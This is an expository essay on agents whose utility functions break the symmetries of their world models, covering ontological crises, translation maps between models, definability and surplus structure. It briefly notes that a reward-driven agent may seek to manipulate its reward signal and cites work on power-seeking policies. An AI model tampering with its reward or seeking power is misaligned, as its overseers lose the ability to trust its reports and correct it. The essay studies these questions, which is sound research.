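# Utility functions that are not invariant under the symmetries of a world model, and how to diagnose them

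## World models, their symmetries and the utilities defined on them

An agent that plans ahead needs a world model to predict the effects of its actions and a utility function to rank the possible outcomes. A world model, or ontology, is a set of states with rules for how the agent's actions change the state and what the agent perceives in each state. A utility function assigns each state a number for how good it is. The two are defined separately, so a utility function need not respect the structure of the world model.

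A utility function can fail to fit a world model by not respecting the model's symmetries. Some models contain states that play exactly the same structural role, so swapping them would change none of the agent's predictions. If the utility function gives those states different values, the agent cares which of them it is in, even though they are alike in every respect in its model. The goal may depend on an accident of notation, the model may leave out something real, or somebody may have written the goal down wrongly. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which one has occurred.

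The problem comes from the study of ontological crises. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term for what happens when an agent whose goal refers to the states of one model adopts a better model, and the goal no longer has a clear meaning. The paper's example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a given temperature. If temperature means the movement of atoms, and the agent adopts a quantum model that makes no reference to atoms, it must translate its goal before it can plan. The reference page *Ontological Crisis* on the forum LessWrong gives a believer's loss of faith in God as the human counterpart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists such crises among the difficulties of relating models at different levels of detail.

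### Finite state models

De Blanc worked with finite state models, which are simple but enough to state the problem exactly. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, the model enters a new state, and the agent receives a percept. The new state depends probabilistically on the action and the previous state, and the percept depends probabilistically on the new state alone.

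A world model with n states consists of an n × n transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and a single output matrix A. The superscript in Tˣ names the action and is not a power. Column j of Tˣ lists the probability of each next state when the agent takes action x in state j. The matrix A has a row for each percept and a column for each state, and its column j lists the probability of each percept in state j. A utility function U is a row of n numbers, one for each state.

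Take a corridor with four cells in a line, numbered 1 to 4. The agent has two actions, "stay" and "move". The first leaves it where it is. The second takes it to an adjacent cell, picked at random where there are two. Its percept is "end" in cells 1 and 4 and "middle" in cells 2 and 3. The transition matrix for "stay" is the identity matrix, and the one for "move" is:

| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 | from 4 |
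|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| to 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| to 3 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| to 4 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |

The output matrix has rows (1, 0, 0, 1) for "end" and (0, 1, 1, 0) for "middle". Suppose the agent's goal is to stand in cell 4, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1).

### Symmetries, orbits and invariance

A symmetry of a model, or automorphism, is a relabelling of its states that leaves all its transition and perception probabilities unchanged. A permutation matrix P, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, represents the relabelling. It is a symmetry when

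PTˣP⁻¹ = Tˣ for every action x, and AP⁻¹ = A.

The first condition means that renaming the states leaves the table of moves unchanged, and the second means that it leaves the table of percepts unchanged.

In the corridor, let P be the reflection that swaps cell 1 with cell 4 and cell 2 with cell 3. P trivially preserves the "stay" matrix. It also preserves the "move" matrix, which is unchanged when the order of its rows and columns is reversed. Both rows of A also read the same backwards. P is therefore a symmetry, and the only one apart from the identity. Swapping only cells 1 and 4 preserves the percepts but not the moves, since cell 1 would then have cell 3 as its neighbour.

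Applying two symmetries in turn, or undoing one, gives a symmetry, so the symmetries form a group. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) proves this for models with several agents, and the same argument works for one agent. The states therefore divide into orbits, where two states share an orbit if some symmetry maps one to the other. The corridor has two orbits, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. A utility function U is invariant if it gives the same value to all states in each orbit, that is, if UP⁻¹ = U for every symmetry P. The invariant utilities on the corridor are therefore those of the form (a, b, b, a). The goal of standing in cell 4 is not invariant, because reflection turns (0, 0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 0, 0).

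An agent cannot use its percepts to distinguish states in the same orbit. Whatever sequence of actions it takes, each possible sequence of percepts has the same probability from cell 1 as from cell 4. Suppose a goal concerns only percepts, and the value of a state is the expected value of the percepts it produces. Then U = uA for some row u of values for percepts, and this utility is always invariant because AP⁻¹ = A. De Blanc considered such goals because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the model changes. He found them unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builder wants, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. The failure of invariance is thus a risk only for agents whose goals concern more than their percepts, the kind de Blanc wanted to build.

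Not every permutation of states is a symmetry. *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, an Alignment Forum post about how an agent unsure of its own goal should combine the candidates, includes an axiom that the labels of the agent's strategies do not matter. A commenter objected that real strategies have internal structure, which arbitrary permutations destroy. The two matrix conditions avoid this problem for states because they allow only relabellings that preserve the structure. An "orbit" can likewise be defined using all permutations or only the symmetries. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), the orbit of a reward function is the set of versions produced by all permutations of the states, and the paper uses it to study how many of these versions make power-seeking optimal. The corridor has 24 permutations of its states but only two symmetries. The goal of standing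 in cell 4 therefore has four versions under all the permutations, one for each cell, but only two under the symmetries, one for each end.

Checking a proposed symmetry takes a few matrix multiplications, but finding all the symmetries of a large model is harder. According to *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Narayanamurthy and Ravindran showed in 2008 that, for models with discrete states, this task is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical except for the names of their nodes. An agent's designers could easily miss some of their model's symmetries.

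### De Blanc's corridor has no symmetry

The running example is adapted from de Blanc's, with important changes. His corridor also has four cells, but the actions are "left" and "right", and the agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which sounds much like standing in cell 4.

Reflection is not a symmetry of this corridor. It turns the matrix for "left" into the matrix for "right", which violates the first condition, and exchanges the two end percepts, which violates the second. The percepts fix both end cells, so the only other candidate is swapping the two middle cells, but that would put the wrong one next to the left end. The only symmetry is therefore the trivial one, so every orbit contains a single state and every utility function is invariant. There is nothing puzzling about an agent in de Blanc's corridor wanting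 the right end, since its percepts distinguish the two ends.

Roboticists define symmetry more broadly. In *MIRROR*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let a symmetry transform the actions and observations together with the states. For example, when a drawer rotates, the camera image changes, and so does the direction in which the robot must pull. Under this definition, mirroring de Blanc's corridor is a symmetry if it swaps the actions "left" and "right" and the end percepts along with the cells. But de Blanc held the actions and percepts fixed, as properties of the agent's embodiment. That seems right for the present question, because the agent's connection to its motors and sensors does not depend on the model's names for hidden states, and the model already represents any difference that appears in actions or percepts.

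### Why the utility stays out of the definition

Liu and colleagues' second departure from the definition above is to require that a symmetry also preserve the reward. This is the usual practice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) has the same requirement, and its standard example is a pole balanced on a moving cart. A pole falling to the right needs the mirror image of the response to a pole falling to the left. If the reflection preserves both the dynamics and the reward, mirror-image states have the same optimal value, and what the agent learns about one carries over to the other. To allow this transfer, the definition has to include the reward.

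The same requirement would make it impossible to diagnose a utility function. If a symmetry also had to leave U unchanged, reflection would no longer count as a symmetry of the corridor once the goal is cell 4. Only the trivial relabelling would remain, and U is invariant under that. For any utility function on any model, the requirement would likewise exclude every relabelling that changed the utility. Every utility function would then pass the test, so passing it would carry no information.

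In *Exploiting Symmetry in Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Asymmetric Rewards*, Sonmez, Junnarkar and Arcak (2024) also defined symmetry on the dynamics alone. They pointed out that several tasks in one environment may share the same dynamics but have different rewards. In one of their test cases, two cars must reach assigned parking spots. A car handles the same way wherever it is and whichever way it points, but the reward depends on the position and orientation of the spot. That reward is not mistaken. The example also isn't a case of the failure discussed here, because the controller receives the cars' positions as input, so moving a car changes what the controller perceives. The condition on A excludes such shifts, which makes symmetries rarer and a utility that breaks one more surprising.

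Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) measured the two kinds of asymmetry separately in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*. At each state and action, they compared the reward and the transition probabilities with their respective averages over the symmetry group. If U is the reward in the corridor, the transition gap is zero everywhere and the reward gap is ½ at each end, so the asymmetry lies entirely in the goal. The paper counts symmetry as broken if either gap is above zero, which suits its aim of avoiding generalisations that would mislead the learner. It also observes that real environments are almost never fully symmetric. The corridor here is an idealisation. A physical corridor would have a draught at one end or a scuff on the floor, though the agent's model might not include such details.

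### Two translations that fit equally well

A non-invariant utility looks odd, but it causes no obvious trouble until the agent changes models. Within a single model, the utility gives the agent a number for each state, and the agent can maximise its expected value like any other agent.

Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one. De Blanc's plan was to build a translation map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old, and to value each new state by the old utility of whatever it maps to. The map is stochastic: it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, so φ is a matrix with a column for each new state. The translated utility is the product Uφ. He set three requirements:

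1. The structure of the two models should determine φ, and the labels of their states should be irrelevant.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that one is a relabelling of the other, φ should be an isomorphism.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one.

De Blanc admitted that the second may seem unnecessary, since an agent has no reason to replace a model with a relabelled copy. He kept it as a special case of the third, which is useful because two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

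To find φ he looked for a pair of maps through which each model could simulate the other. Write ψ for the map back from old states to new ones. (De Blanc wrote φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give about the same answer as predicting in the new model directly. So ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for every action, and φT₁ˣψ close to T₀ˣ. Percepts should agree as well, with A₀φ close to A₁ and A₁ψ close to A₀. This is the sensor condition as de Blanc's prose gives it. His printed formula has the product φ⁻¹A₀φ in its place, and those matrices do not multiply, because A₀ has a row for each percept where φ⁻¹ needs one for each old state. With the prose version, the quantity to minimise is

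L(φ, ψ) = Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero when the matrices match.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that discovers its corridor has five cells, not four. He searched for φ by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and improves them in small steps, and found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, φ sent each end to the corresponding end and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as intuition suggests.

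He had chosen a corridor whose ends the agent could tell apart. For a model with a symmetry P, the method has no single answer. Take any pair (φ, ψ) and follow φ with the symmetry, so that the new pair is (Pφ, ψP⁻¹). Each part of L keeps its value:

- In the first sum, ψP⁻¹T₀ˣPφ equals ψT₀ˣφ, because P is a symmetry of the old model.
- In the second, the approximation becomes P(φT₁ˣψ)P⁻¹. Its target T₀ˣ equals PT₀ˣP⁻¹, so rows and columns have changed places in the same way on both sides, and the total divergence is the same.
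- In the third term, A₀Pφ equals A₀φ.
- In the fourth, A₁ψP⁻¹ stands against A₀, which equals A₀P⁻¹. Again only the order of the columns has changed.

If φ fits, then φ followed by a symmetry P fits equally well. The two maps yield the utilities Uφ and UPφ. If U is invariant, these are equal and the choice of map does not matter. If U is not invariant, they differ whenever the rows of φ are linearly independent, as they are for every isomorphism. If φ blurs the old states together, so that its rows are linearly dependent, the two utilities may happen to agree, but an agent could hardly count on that.

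Suppose the new model is the same four-cell corridor, with its cells renamed a, b, c and d from one end to the other. Two isomorphisms map it back to the old model, one sending d to cell 4 and the other sending a to cell 4, and both fit perfectly. The agent's goal is to stand in d under the first and in a under the second. A hill-climbing search's random starting point determines which isomorphism it finds.

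De Blanc's first two requirements contradict each other here. If only structure determines φ, then relabelling the old model by P must turn φ into Pφ. But P is a symmetry, so the relabelled model is the old model itself, and φ must equal Pφ. Since φ is an isomorphism and therefore invertible, P would have to be the trivial relabelling, which it is not. Averaging the two isomorphisms, so that a and d each map half to cell 1 and half to cell 4, would satisfy the first requirement but violate the second, and it would erase the agent's preference for one end.

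A different measure of fit would not help. The proof requires only that D stay unchanged when both arguments are relabelled in the same way, which is true of any measure that ignores labels. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion from 2011, one reader reasonably complained that the choice of Kullback–Leibler divergence was unexplained and noted that it gives different results when its arguments are swapped. Another reader thought that looking for specific algorithms was "at least highly premature", given how many hard philosophical problems the choice of ontology involves. The contradiction between the first two requirements gives some support to this view, since it arises before anyone has picked an algorithm.

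The more recent *Natural Latents* addresses the related question of when a translation exists. It gives conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its internal variables are a function of another agent's. A symmetric model has the opposite problem because it allows too many translations.

### A preference for invariant utilities

Thomas Colthurst suggested in 2013 that symmetry should be a factor in choosing the new utility function. His comment on de Blanc's paper, which LessWrong lists as "Thoughts on 'Ontological Crises'", makes two objections. The smaller one is that φ need not be constructed, because evidence strong enough to make an agent change its model will usually also suggest how the old states relate to the new ones, much as special relativity came with rules for converting velocities. In the corridor, this helps only if the evidence comes from outside the agent's percepts,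 for example from a builder who points at the old cell 4. If the agent began with no idea which end it was at, its percepts would support both maps equally.

Colthurst's larger objection is that Uφ is often the wrong utility even when φ is right. Suppose an agent wants to reach the high end of a line with ten positions, then learns that there are a hundred. If φ maps each block of ten new positions to one old position, Uφ rises in steps, and the agent is indifferent to progress within a step. A stochastic φ can smooth the steps, so the objection is weaker against de Blanc's actual proposal. Colthurst would instead start from a prior over utility functions, which weights them by plausibility. The agent would pick the most plausible function whose average over the new states that map to a given old state equals the old state's utility. The prior would favour utilities that are smooth, simple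 and invariant under symmetries compatible with the agent's actions. He did not mention percepts, so his condition on symmetries is somewhat easier to meet than the one defined above.

This preference is soft, so other considerations can outweigh it, and in the corridor they always do. When φ matches new states to old ones one to one, the condition on averages fixes the new utility completely, so the new utility keeps the old one's asymmetry regardless of the prior. Colthurst's preference can shape a utility only where the new model has more detail than the old. It also doesn't explain why the old utility was asymmetric. Colthurst left it to the designer to supply good higher-order preferences of this kind along with a good initial goal, and thought that in some cases no answer was right or wrong in advance.

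Without that explanation, an agent cannot know whether losing the asymmetry would be a gain or a loss. There are three main readings of the agent that wants cell 4. The first is that its utility tracks surplus structure, a difference between representations that corresponds to no difference in what they represent. Someone had to number the cells from one end, and the goal depends on which end that was. The second is that the model lacks a distinction, perhaps because cell 4 has a charging point that appears in neither the transitions nor the percepts. The third is a specification error. For example, the designer may have meant "stand at an end of the corridor" but given a value to only one end.

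## What a non-invariant utility adds to its model

On any of these readings, the utility function distinguishes between states that the model does not distinguish. In logical terms, if a utility function on a finite model is not invariant, no description in the model's own terms, however long, picks out the states it favours, so the distinction must come from outside the model. In the corridor, whether this extra information changes what the agent does depends on where the agent believes it started.

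### What a structure can define

A structure, in logic, is a set of objects with relations among them. A finite state model can be treated as a structure whose objects are the states and whose relations are given by the matrix entries, such as "action x leads from state j to state i with probability ½" or "state j always produces the percept 'end'". The automorphisms of this structure are the symmetries of the model. A first-order formula combines such relations using "and", "or", "not", "equals", "for every state" and "there is a state". A formula about an unspecified state y defines the set of states for which it is true. In the corridor, "y produces the percept 'end'" defines the set {1, 4}.

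Every automorphism preserves whatever a formula defines (Shahryari 2014, *On Logically Cyclic Groups*). An automorphism leaves the basic relations unchanged, so a basic statement holds of some states exactly when it holds of their images. This remains true when statements are combined with "and", "or" and "not". It also remains true when "there is a state" is added, because an automorphism maps the set of states onto itself. Any formula true of cell 4 is therefore also true of cell 1. "The cell numbered 4" is not a formula, since the numbers are not among the model's relations.

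Philosophers call a similar condition supervenience. For instance, moral properties supervene on factual ones if any two situations with the same facts must also be morally alike. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, says that within a single model, Q supervenes on P if every automorphism for P is also one for Q. A non-invariant utility fails this test, so the agent's values do not supervene on the facts in its model. Anyone who thinks values must supervene on facts will suspect either that the model is missing facts or that the utility is wrong.

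### The converse, in finite and infinite models

In a finite structure the converse also holds: if every automorphism preserves a set, some formula defines it. Shahryari proves this for single elements of finite groups by writing the group's whole multiplication table into one formula. The same trick works for the corridor (the adaptation is worked here). The formula is:

There are four different states x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ that have all the transition and percept probabilities listed for cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, and y is x₄.

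Any four states that satisfy this description give a relabelling that leaves the tables unchanged. This relabelling is a symmetry, and it maps cell 4 to y, so the formula defines the orbit {1, 4}. A similar formula defines each orbit of any finite model, and a list of orbits with their values defines any invariant utility. The invariant utilities on a finite model are therefore exactly the definable ones. According to Van Gucht's *BP-Completeness*, Bancilhon and Paredaens showed a more general result, that a first-order formula can extract a relation from a finite database if and only if every automorphism of the database preserves the relation.

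Definability in this sense is a weak condition. The formula for a large model would be enormous, and van Benthem remarks that a definition too unwieldy for anyone to grasp hardly counts as a burdensome reduction. De Blanc's corridor has only the trivial symmetry, so a formula can define any goal there. That includes the pointless goal of standing in cell 1 or cell 3, which the test does not detect because it detects only goals that need information from outside the model.

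Infinite models need a stronger test than invariance. Suppose an agent wants to stand in an even-numbered cell of a corridor with one end and infinitely many cells, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The corridor's only symmetry is the trivial one, because any symmetry must keep the end cell in place, and therefore its neighbour, and so on down the line. Every utility is therefore invariant, even though no first-order formula in the model's terms defines the even cells.

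Svenonius proved in 1959, in Shahryari's statement of the theorem, that a relation is definable if and only if every automorphism of every elementary extension preserves it. An elementary extension is a larger structure that contains the original and agrees with it on every first-order statement about the original objects. The extension must include the relation being tested along with the others. One extension of the infinite corridor adds a separate corridor that is endless in both directions, with alternating even and odd cells. Shifting the added corridor by one cell is an automorphism, because it preserves every transition and percept, but it swaps that corridor's even and odd cells. "Even" is therefore not definable in the original corridor.

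In *A Combinatorial Version of the Svenonius Theorem on Definability*, Semenov and Soprunov (2013) avoid the larger structures by using permutations of infinite sequences of the original objects and requiring these permutations to preserve a relation in all but finitely many places. But their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

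Svenonius's original theorem was about theories, which can have many models, so it matters to an agent that is unsure which model is right. Suppose that in every model of a theory, the automorphisms for the old vocabulary also preserve some new predicate. The theory then implies that at least one of a list of definitions is correct, but van Benthem stresses that no single definition may work in every model. For example, a theory might imply only that the good states are either exactly the ends or exactly the middle cells. The goal is invariant in each model, but the agent cannot state it until it finds out which model it is in.

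### The same test in logic and measurement

Tarski used invariance to define logical notions. In a 1966 lecture, published as *What are Logical Notions?* (Tarski, 1986), he started from Felix Klein's classification of geometries by the transformations that leave their notions unchanged. The more transformations a geometry allows, the fewer distinctions can be made in it. Euclidean geometry allows uniform enlargement, so a centimetre is indistinguishable from a yard, and topology allows any continuous deformation, so a polygon is also indistinguishable from a circle. Tarski extended this to the widest class of transformations, proposing that a notion is logical if every one-to-one transformation of the world onto itself leaves it unchanged. The only classes of individuals that meet this condition are the class of everything and the empty class.

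That standard permits all 24 permutations of the corridor's cells, so only a constant utility would be invariant. Tarski also described the opposite extreme, in which a geometer names four suitable points and permits only transformations that leave them in place. This amounts to introducing coordinates, and it leaves only the identity transformation. Numbering the corridor's cells and treating the numbers as part of its structure would have the same effect.

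Measurement theorists use a similar test to decide which statements about numerical scales are meaningful. If yesterday was 10 degrees Celsius and today is 20, "today is twice as warm as yesterday" is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 50 and 68. Its truth depends on the choice of scale, not on temperature alone. R. Duncan Luce extended the idea from statements about scales to any relation on a structure. Roberts's *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness* argues that the test must extend beyond automorphisms to endomorphisms, which map a structure into itself and preserve its relations but may send different objects to the same one.

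This stricter test gives the same result for the corridor (worked here). A map that preserves percepts must send cell 1 to one of the ends. If it sends cell 1 to itself, preserving the moves forces cells 2, 3 and 4, in turn, to stay in place. If it sends cell 1 to cell 4, the same steps produce the reflection.

### Splitting the utility in two

Any utility function on a finite model divides into a part that respects the symmetries and a part that does not. Let G be the group of symmetries and |G| their number. The average of U over the symmetries is

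Ū = (1/|G|) Σ UP⁻¹, with the sum over every P in G.

Ū gives each state the mean value of U over its orbit. The remainder, U − Ū, is the asymmetric part, and it sums to zero on each orbit. In the corridor, where U = (0, 0, 0, 1), the split is

(0, 0, 0, 1) = (½, 0, 0, ½) + (−½, 0, 0, ½).

The average is a mild liking for both ends, and the asymmetric part is a preference for one end over the other. Someone who had the model without its cell numbers, and knew that the agent wanted exactly one end, could reconstruct Ū but not U. They would need one more bit of information to identify which end the agent wanted.

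### When the asymmetric part cannot affect choice

That bit can be useless to the agent. Write its starting belief as a column b that lists the probability of beginning in each state. The belief is symmetric if Pb = b for every symmetry P. In the corridor, this means that the agent thinks cell 1 as likely as cell 4, and cell 2 as likely as cell 3. Let a policy be any rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action from the actions and percepts so far. The central result is:

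If the starting belief is symmetric and the agent sees only its percepts, every policy has the same expected utility under U as under Ū.

The proof, worked here, follows the agent's belief through an arbitrary history. Suppose the agent takes actions x₁, …, xₜ and receives percepts o₁, …, oₜ. For each percept o, let Sₒ be the diagonal matrix with row o of the output matrix A along its diagonal. Multiplying a column of state probabilities by Sₒ weights each state by the chance that it produces o. Then

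w = S(oₜ)T(xₜ) ⋯ S(o₁)T(x₁)b

is a column whose entry for each state is the probability, given those actions, that the percepts occur and the agent ends in that state. Here S(o) and T(x) are Sₒ and Tˣ, written on one line. Scaling w so that it sums to 1 gives the agent's belief after the history. As *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) notes, this belief is all that an agent needs to retain from its history in order to act optimally.

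1. The condition AP⁻¹ = A implies PSₒP⁻¹ = Sₒ for every percept, and PTˣP⁻¹ = Tˣ holds for every action. Moving P through the product from left to right therefore changes none of the matrices and leaves Pb at the end.
2. Since Pb = b, it follows that Pw = w. The agent's belief is still symmetric after any history.
3. Hence Uw = UP⁻¹Pw = UP⁻¹w for every symmetry P. Averaging over the symmetries gives Uw = Ūw.
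4. A policy only determines how likely each history is. Weighting the histories accordingly and summing gives equal expected utilities at time t, and adding up over time, with or without discounting, keeps them equal.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* proves a closely related result. If two decision problems differ only in their labels, a policy for one has the same expected return as its relabelled copy for the other. When the labels of actions and percepts stay fixed, the copy is identical to the original policy, because policies never refer to hidden states. Each policy therefore has the same expected return under U as under the relabelled utility UP⁻¹, and averaging over P gives the result above.

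An agent that wants cell 4 will thus behave exactly like one that wants cell 1, or one that wants either end half as much. It will look for an end and stay there, and its choices won't show which end it wanted. An agent with U = (−1, 0, 0, 1), which wants to avoid cell 1 as much as it wants to reach cell 4, would have no reason to choose one action over another, since its average utility is zero everywhere.

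The assumption that the agent sees only its percepts is easy to violate by accident. In most reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward as a signal. If the agent in the corridor got a reward of 1 on reaching cell 4, it would know where it was. The reward would then be a percept, so it would belong in the output matrix, where it would break the symmetry.

### An agent that knows where it began

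Now suppose the agent knows that it began in cell 1. It can then keep track of its position using the same percepts as before. Its first move takes it to cell 2, where it perceives "middle". If it perceives "end" after its next move, it is back in cell 1, and if it perceives "middle" again, it is in cell 3. In general, an agent that leaves one end has returned to it at the next "end" if it visited middle cells an odd number of times in between, and has reached the other end if that number was even.

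If the agent collects the value of its state at each time step, the two utilities now lead to different plans. Under Ū, the agent is already in one of the best cells and should stay. Under U, staying earns nothing, so the agent should keep moving until it can tell from its percepts that it has reached cell 4, then stop. Getting there from cell 1 takes nine moves on average. (If h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the expected numbers of moves to cell 4 from cells 1, 2 and 3, then h₁ = 1 + h₂, h₂ = 1 + ½h₁ + ½h₃ and h₃ = 1 + ½h₂, which gives 9, 8 and 5.) If the agent has fewer than three moves left, it cannot reach cell 4, and all plans are equally good under U.

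Certainty about the start is not necessary. Suppose the agent is at an end and thinks it is in cell 1 with probability q, where q is above ½. Staying earns 1 − q per step on average under U, while standing at the far end earns q. On the way across, the agent spends on average at most six steps in the middle cells, where it earns nothing. Crossing is therefore sure to beat staying if the agent can expect to spend more than 6(1 − q)/(2q − 1) steps at the far end. For q = 0.55 that is 27 steps. With enough time ahead of it, even a slight lean towards one end brings the asymmetric part of the utility back into play. (These figures, too, are worked here.)

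The agent's belief has changed, but the definition of a symmetry so far ignores it. Researchers differ over whether to include it. Liu and colleagues list a starting distribution among the components of a decision problem but do not require a symmetry to preserve it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* does require this, as does *Morphologically Symmetric Reinforcement Learning for Ambidextrous Bimanual Manipulation* (2025), which concerns two-armed robots. If the starting belief counts as part of the model, a symmetry must also satisfy Pb = b. Reflection turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0, 1), so it is no longer a symmetry. That leaves only the trivial symmetry, under which U is invariant.

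By the finite converse, some formula that can refer to the starting cell must now define cell 4, and "the end where I did not begin" is one. Logicians call this definability with a parameter. Shahryari's example is the rational numbers under addition. Multiplying every number by 2 preserves all sums, so no formula that uses only addition can define ⅔. Once 1 has a name, ⅔ can be defined as the x for which x + x + x = 1 + 1. The starting cell is the parameter in the corridor, as 1 is in this example.

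The restated goal agrees with U only for an agent that began in cell 1. An agent that began in cell 4 would stay under U but cross under the restated goal. An agent that knows where it started may never face a choice on which the two goals differ, but its designer should still want to know which goal it has, because the next copy may start somewhere else.

Including the belief also reduces the harm from having two equally good translation maps. Suppose again that the agent adopts a model with cells a to d, and that it translates its belief and its utility with the same isomorphism. One map puts the agent in a with the goal of reaching d, and the other puts it in d with the goal of reaching a, so it crosses the corridor either way. The new utility is Uφ and the new belief is φ⁻¹b, so φ cancels and every policy keeps its old expected utility. The arbitrary choice of map still does harm if the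 agent doesn't know which end it is at in the old model and then learns, say from its builder, that it is in cell a of the new one. Whether it should stay or cross then depends on which map its search happened to find.

### The first diagnostic question

Anyone diagnosing a non-invariant utility should first check whether the asymmetry affects any choice the agent could face and, if it does, what breaks the symmetry. If it affects none, a designer can replace U with Ū without changing how the agent ranks its options.

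"Could face" has to include choices outside the present model. An agent with no idea which end it is at cannot use its preference for cell 4, but it would give up some utility for a lamp that lit up only there. With the lamp it could average 1 per step in the long run instead of ½, whereas under Ū the lamp would be worthless. The lamp would break the symmetry by adding a percept. A button that carried the agent straight to cell 4 would break it by adding an action, and knowledge of the start breaks it through the belief. Each of these distinguishes cell 4 by something other than its number. If nothing like this can be found, the preference may only reflect how the cells were numbered.

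## The first reading: the utility tracks surplus structure

If cells 1 and 4 differ only in their numbers, an agent that wants cell 4 seems to care about the numbering rather than the corridor. Philosophers of physics face the same problem with theories. In *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, Ismael and van Fraassen (2003) say that a theory has surplus structure when it provides several representations of one physical situation. The usual example is absolute velocity. Newton's physics gives every body a velocity relative to space itself, but adding the same constant velocity to every body in the universe would change nothing measurable. Many philosophers conclude that there are no absolute velocities.

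The same reasoning applied to a goal runs as follows:

1. States that a symmetry maps to one another differ only in how the model represents them.
2. A goal should not depend on how a model represents things.
3. So the agent should drop the asymmetric part of its utility and keep the average, Ū.

In the corridor, this would replace (0, 0, 0, 1) with (½, 0, 0, ½). The physics literature is mostly relevant to the first premise, since it is about when a symmetry shows that two descriptions are of the same thing. Whether the second premise holds is an ethical question.

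### Which symmetries reveal redundancy

Ismael and van Fraassen treat a theory as a space of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, together with laws that select the physically possible ones. A symmetry of a world maps that world onto itself, as a half-turn does with the letter O but not with the letter P. A symmetry of a theory maps each world to one that obeys the laws exactly when the original does.

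Symmetries of a theory, so defined, are too common to be a sign of redundancy. Any reshuffling of the lawful worlds among themselves qualifies, so some symmetry links each lawful world to every other. Treating linked worlds as the same would leave only one physically possible world. *On Surplus Structure Arguments* (Fletcher, 2018) explains how Gordon Belot later turned this problem into a challenge. Philosophers tend to assume that a symmetry is any transformation that maps solutions of a theory's equations to solutions, and that two solutions are physically equivalent exactly when a symmetry relates them. Together these assumptions make all solutions equivalent. Belot invited his readers to find a general and interesting formal definition of symmetry that avoids this result.

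Ismael and van Fraassen's way out is to add something from outside the theory. They call a feature qualitative if people can perceive it directly, and they sort transformations by whether they preserve the laws and the qualities:

| Preserves the laws | Preserves all qualities | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | a real difference, though not a visible one |
| yes | no | distinct possible worlds |
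| yes | yes | surplus structure |

A toy theory illustrates the middle row. It has three objects, each of which is either a black triangle or an orange square. (The law as printed requires all three to be alike, but the paper counts four possible worlds, with zero to three black triangles, so the law must be meant to apply to each object separately.) Exchanging triangles with squares and black with orange turns every lawful world into a lawful world, but it turns a world of three black triangles into one of three orange squares, which looks different.

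An example for the bottom row is any theory with an added hidden quantity that no law connects with anything observable. Permuting that quantity's values preserves both the laws and the appearances. A less trivial case comes from Clark Glymour, who imagined a version of Newton's physics in which force is the sum of two quantities, "morce" and "gorce". Shifting some amount from one to the other leaves the force, and hence all motion, unchanged. An agent that aims to maximise morce would be a pure case of the first reading, and neither it nor anyone else could ever find out how well it was doing.

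A rotating bucket is harder to classify. Newton's theory distinguishes it from a bucket at rest, but the two look alike when empty. Consider a transformation that swaps a world containing only the rotating bucket with one containing only the resting bucket, and leaves all other worlds alone. Taken literally, the table puts this swap in the bottom row, since it preserves the laws and every visible quality. Ismael and van Fraassen still count the difference as real, because it would show if somebody filled the buckets with water. They mean to exclude only differences that have no visible effect in any physically possible circumstances. Shamik Dasgupta added a condition that may help in a later version of the argument, which Fletcher also discusses. He requires a symmetry to come from a general recipe. The recipe "stop all rotation" would also stop buckets full of water, which would visibly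 change the water's surface.

### Two ends or one?

In a finite state model, the transition matrices correspond to the laws and the output matrix to the qualities. A symmetry must, by definition, preserve both. So if each state of the corridor stands for a whole situation, reflection belongs in the bottom row, but if the states stand for places within one world, reflection is a symmetry of that world. Ismael and van Fraassen insist that such symmetries do not show that anything in the world is redundant, since a world of two identical spheres still contains two spheres.

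*We Have Never Been Sophisticated* (Bradley and Weatherall, 2025) draws much the same line within physics. Each point in phase space stands for an entire configuration of a system, given by its positions and momenta, and there may be practical reasons to merge points that are related by a symmetry. Points in spacetime stand for locations, and merging those would be absurd because the theory could no longer represent two events as happening in different places.

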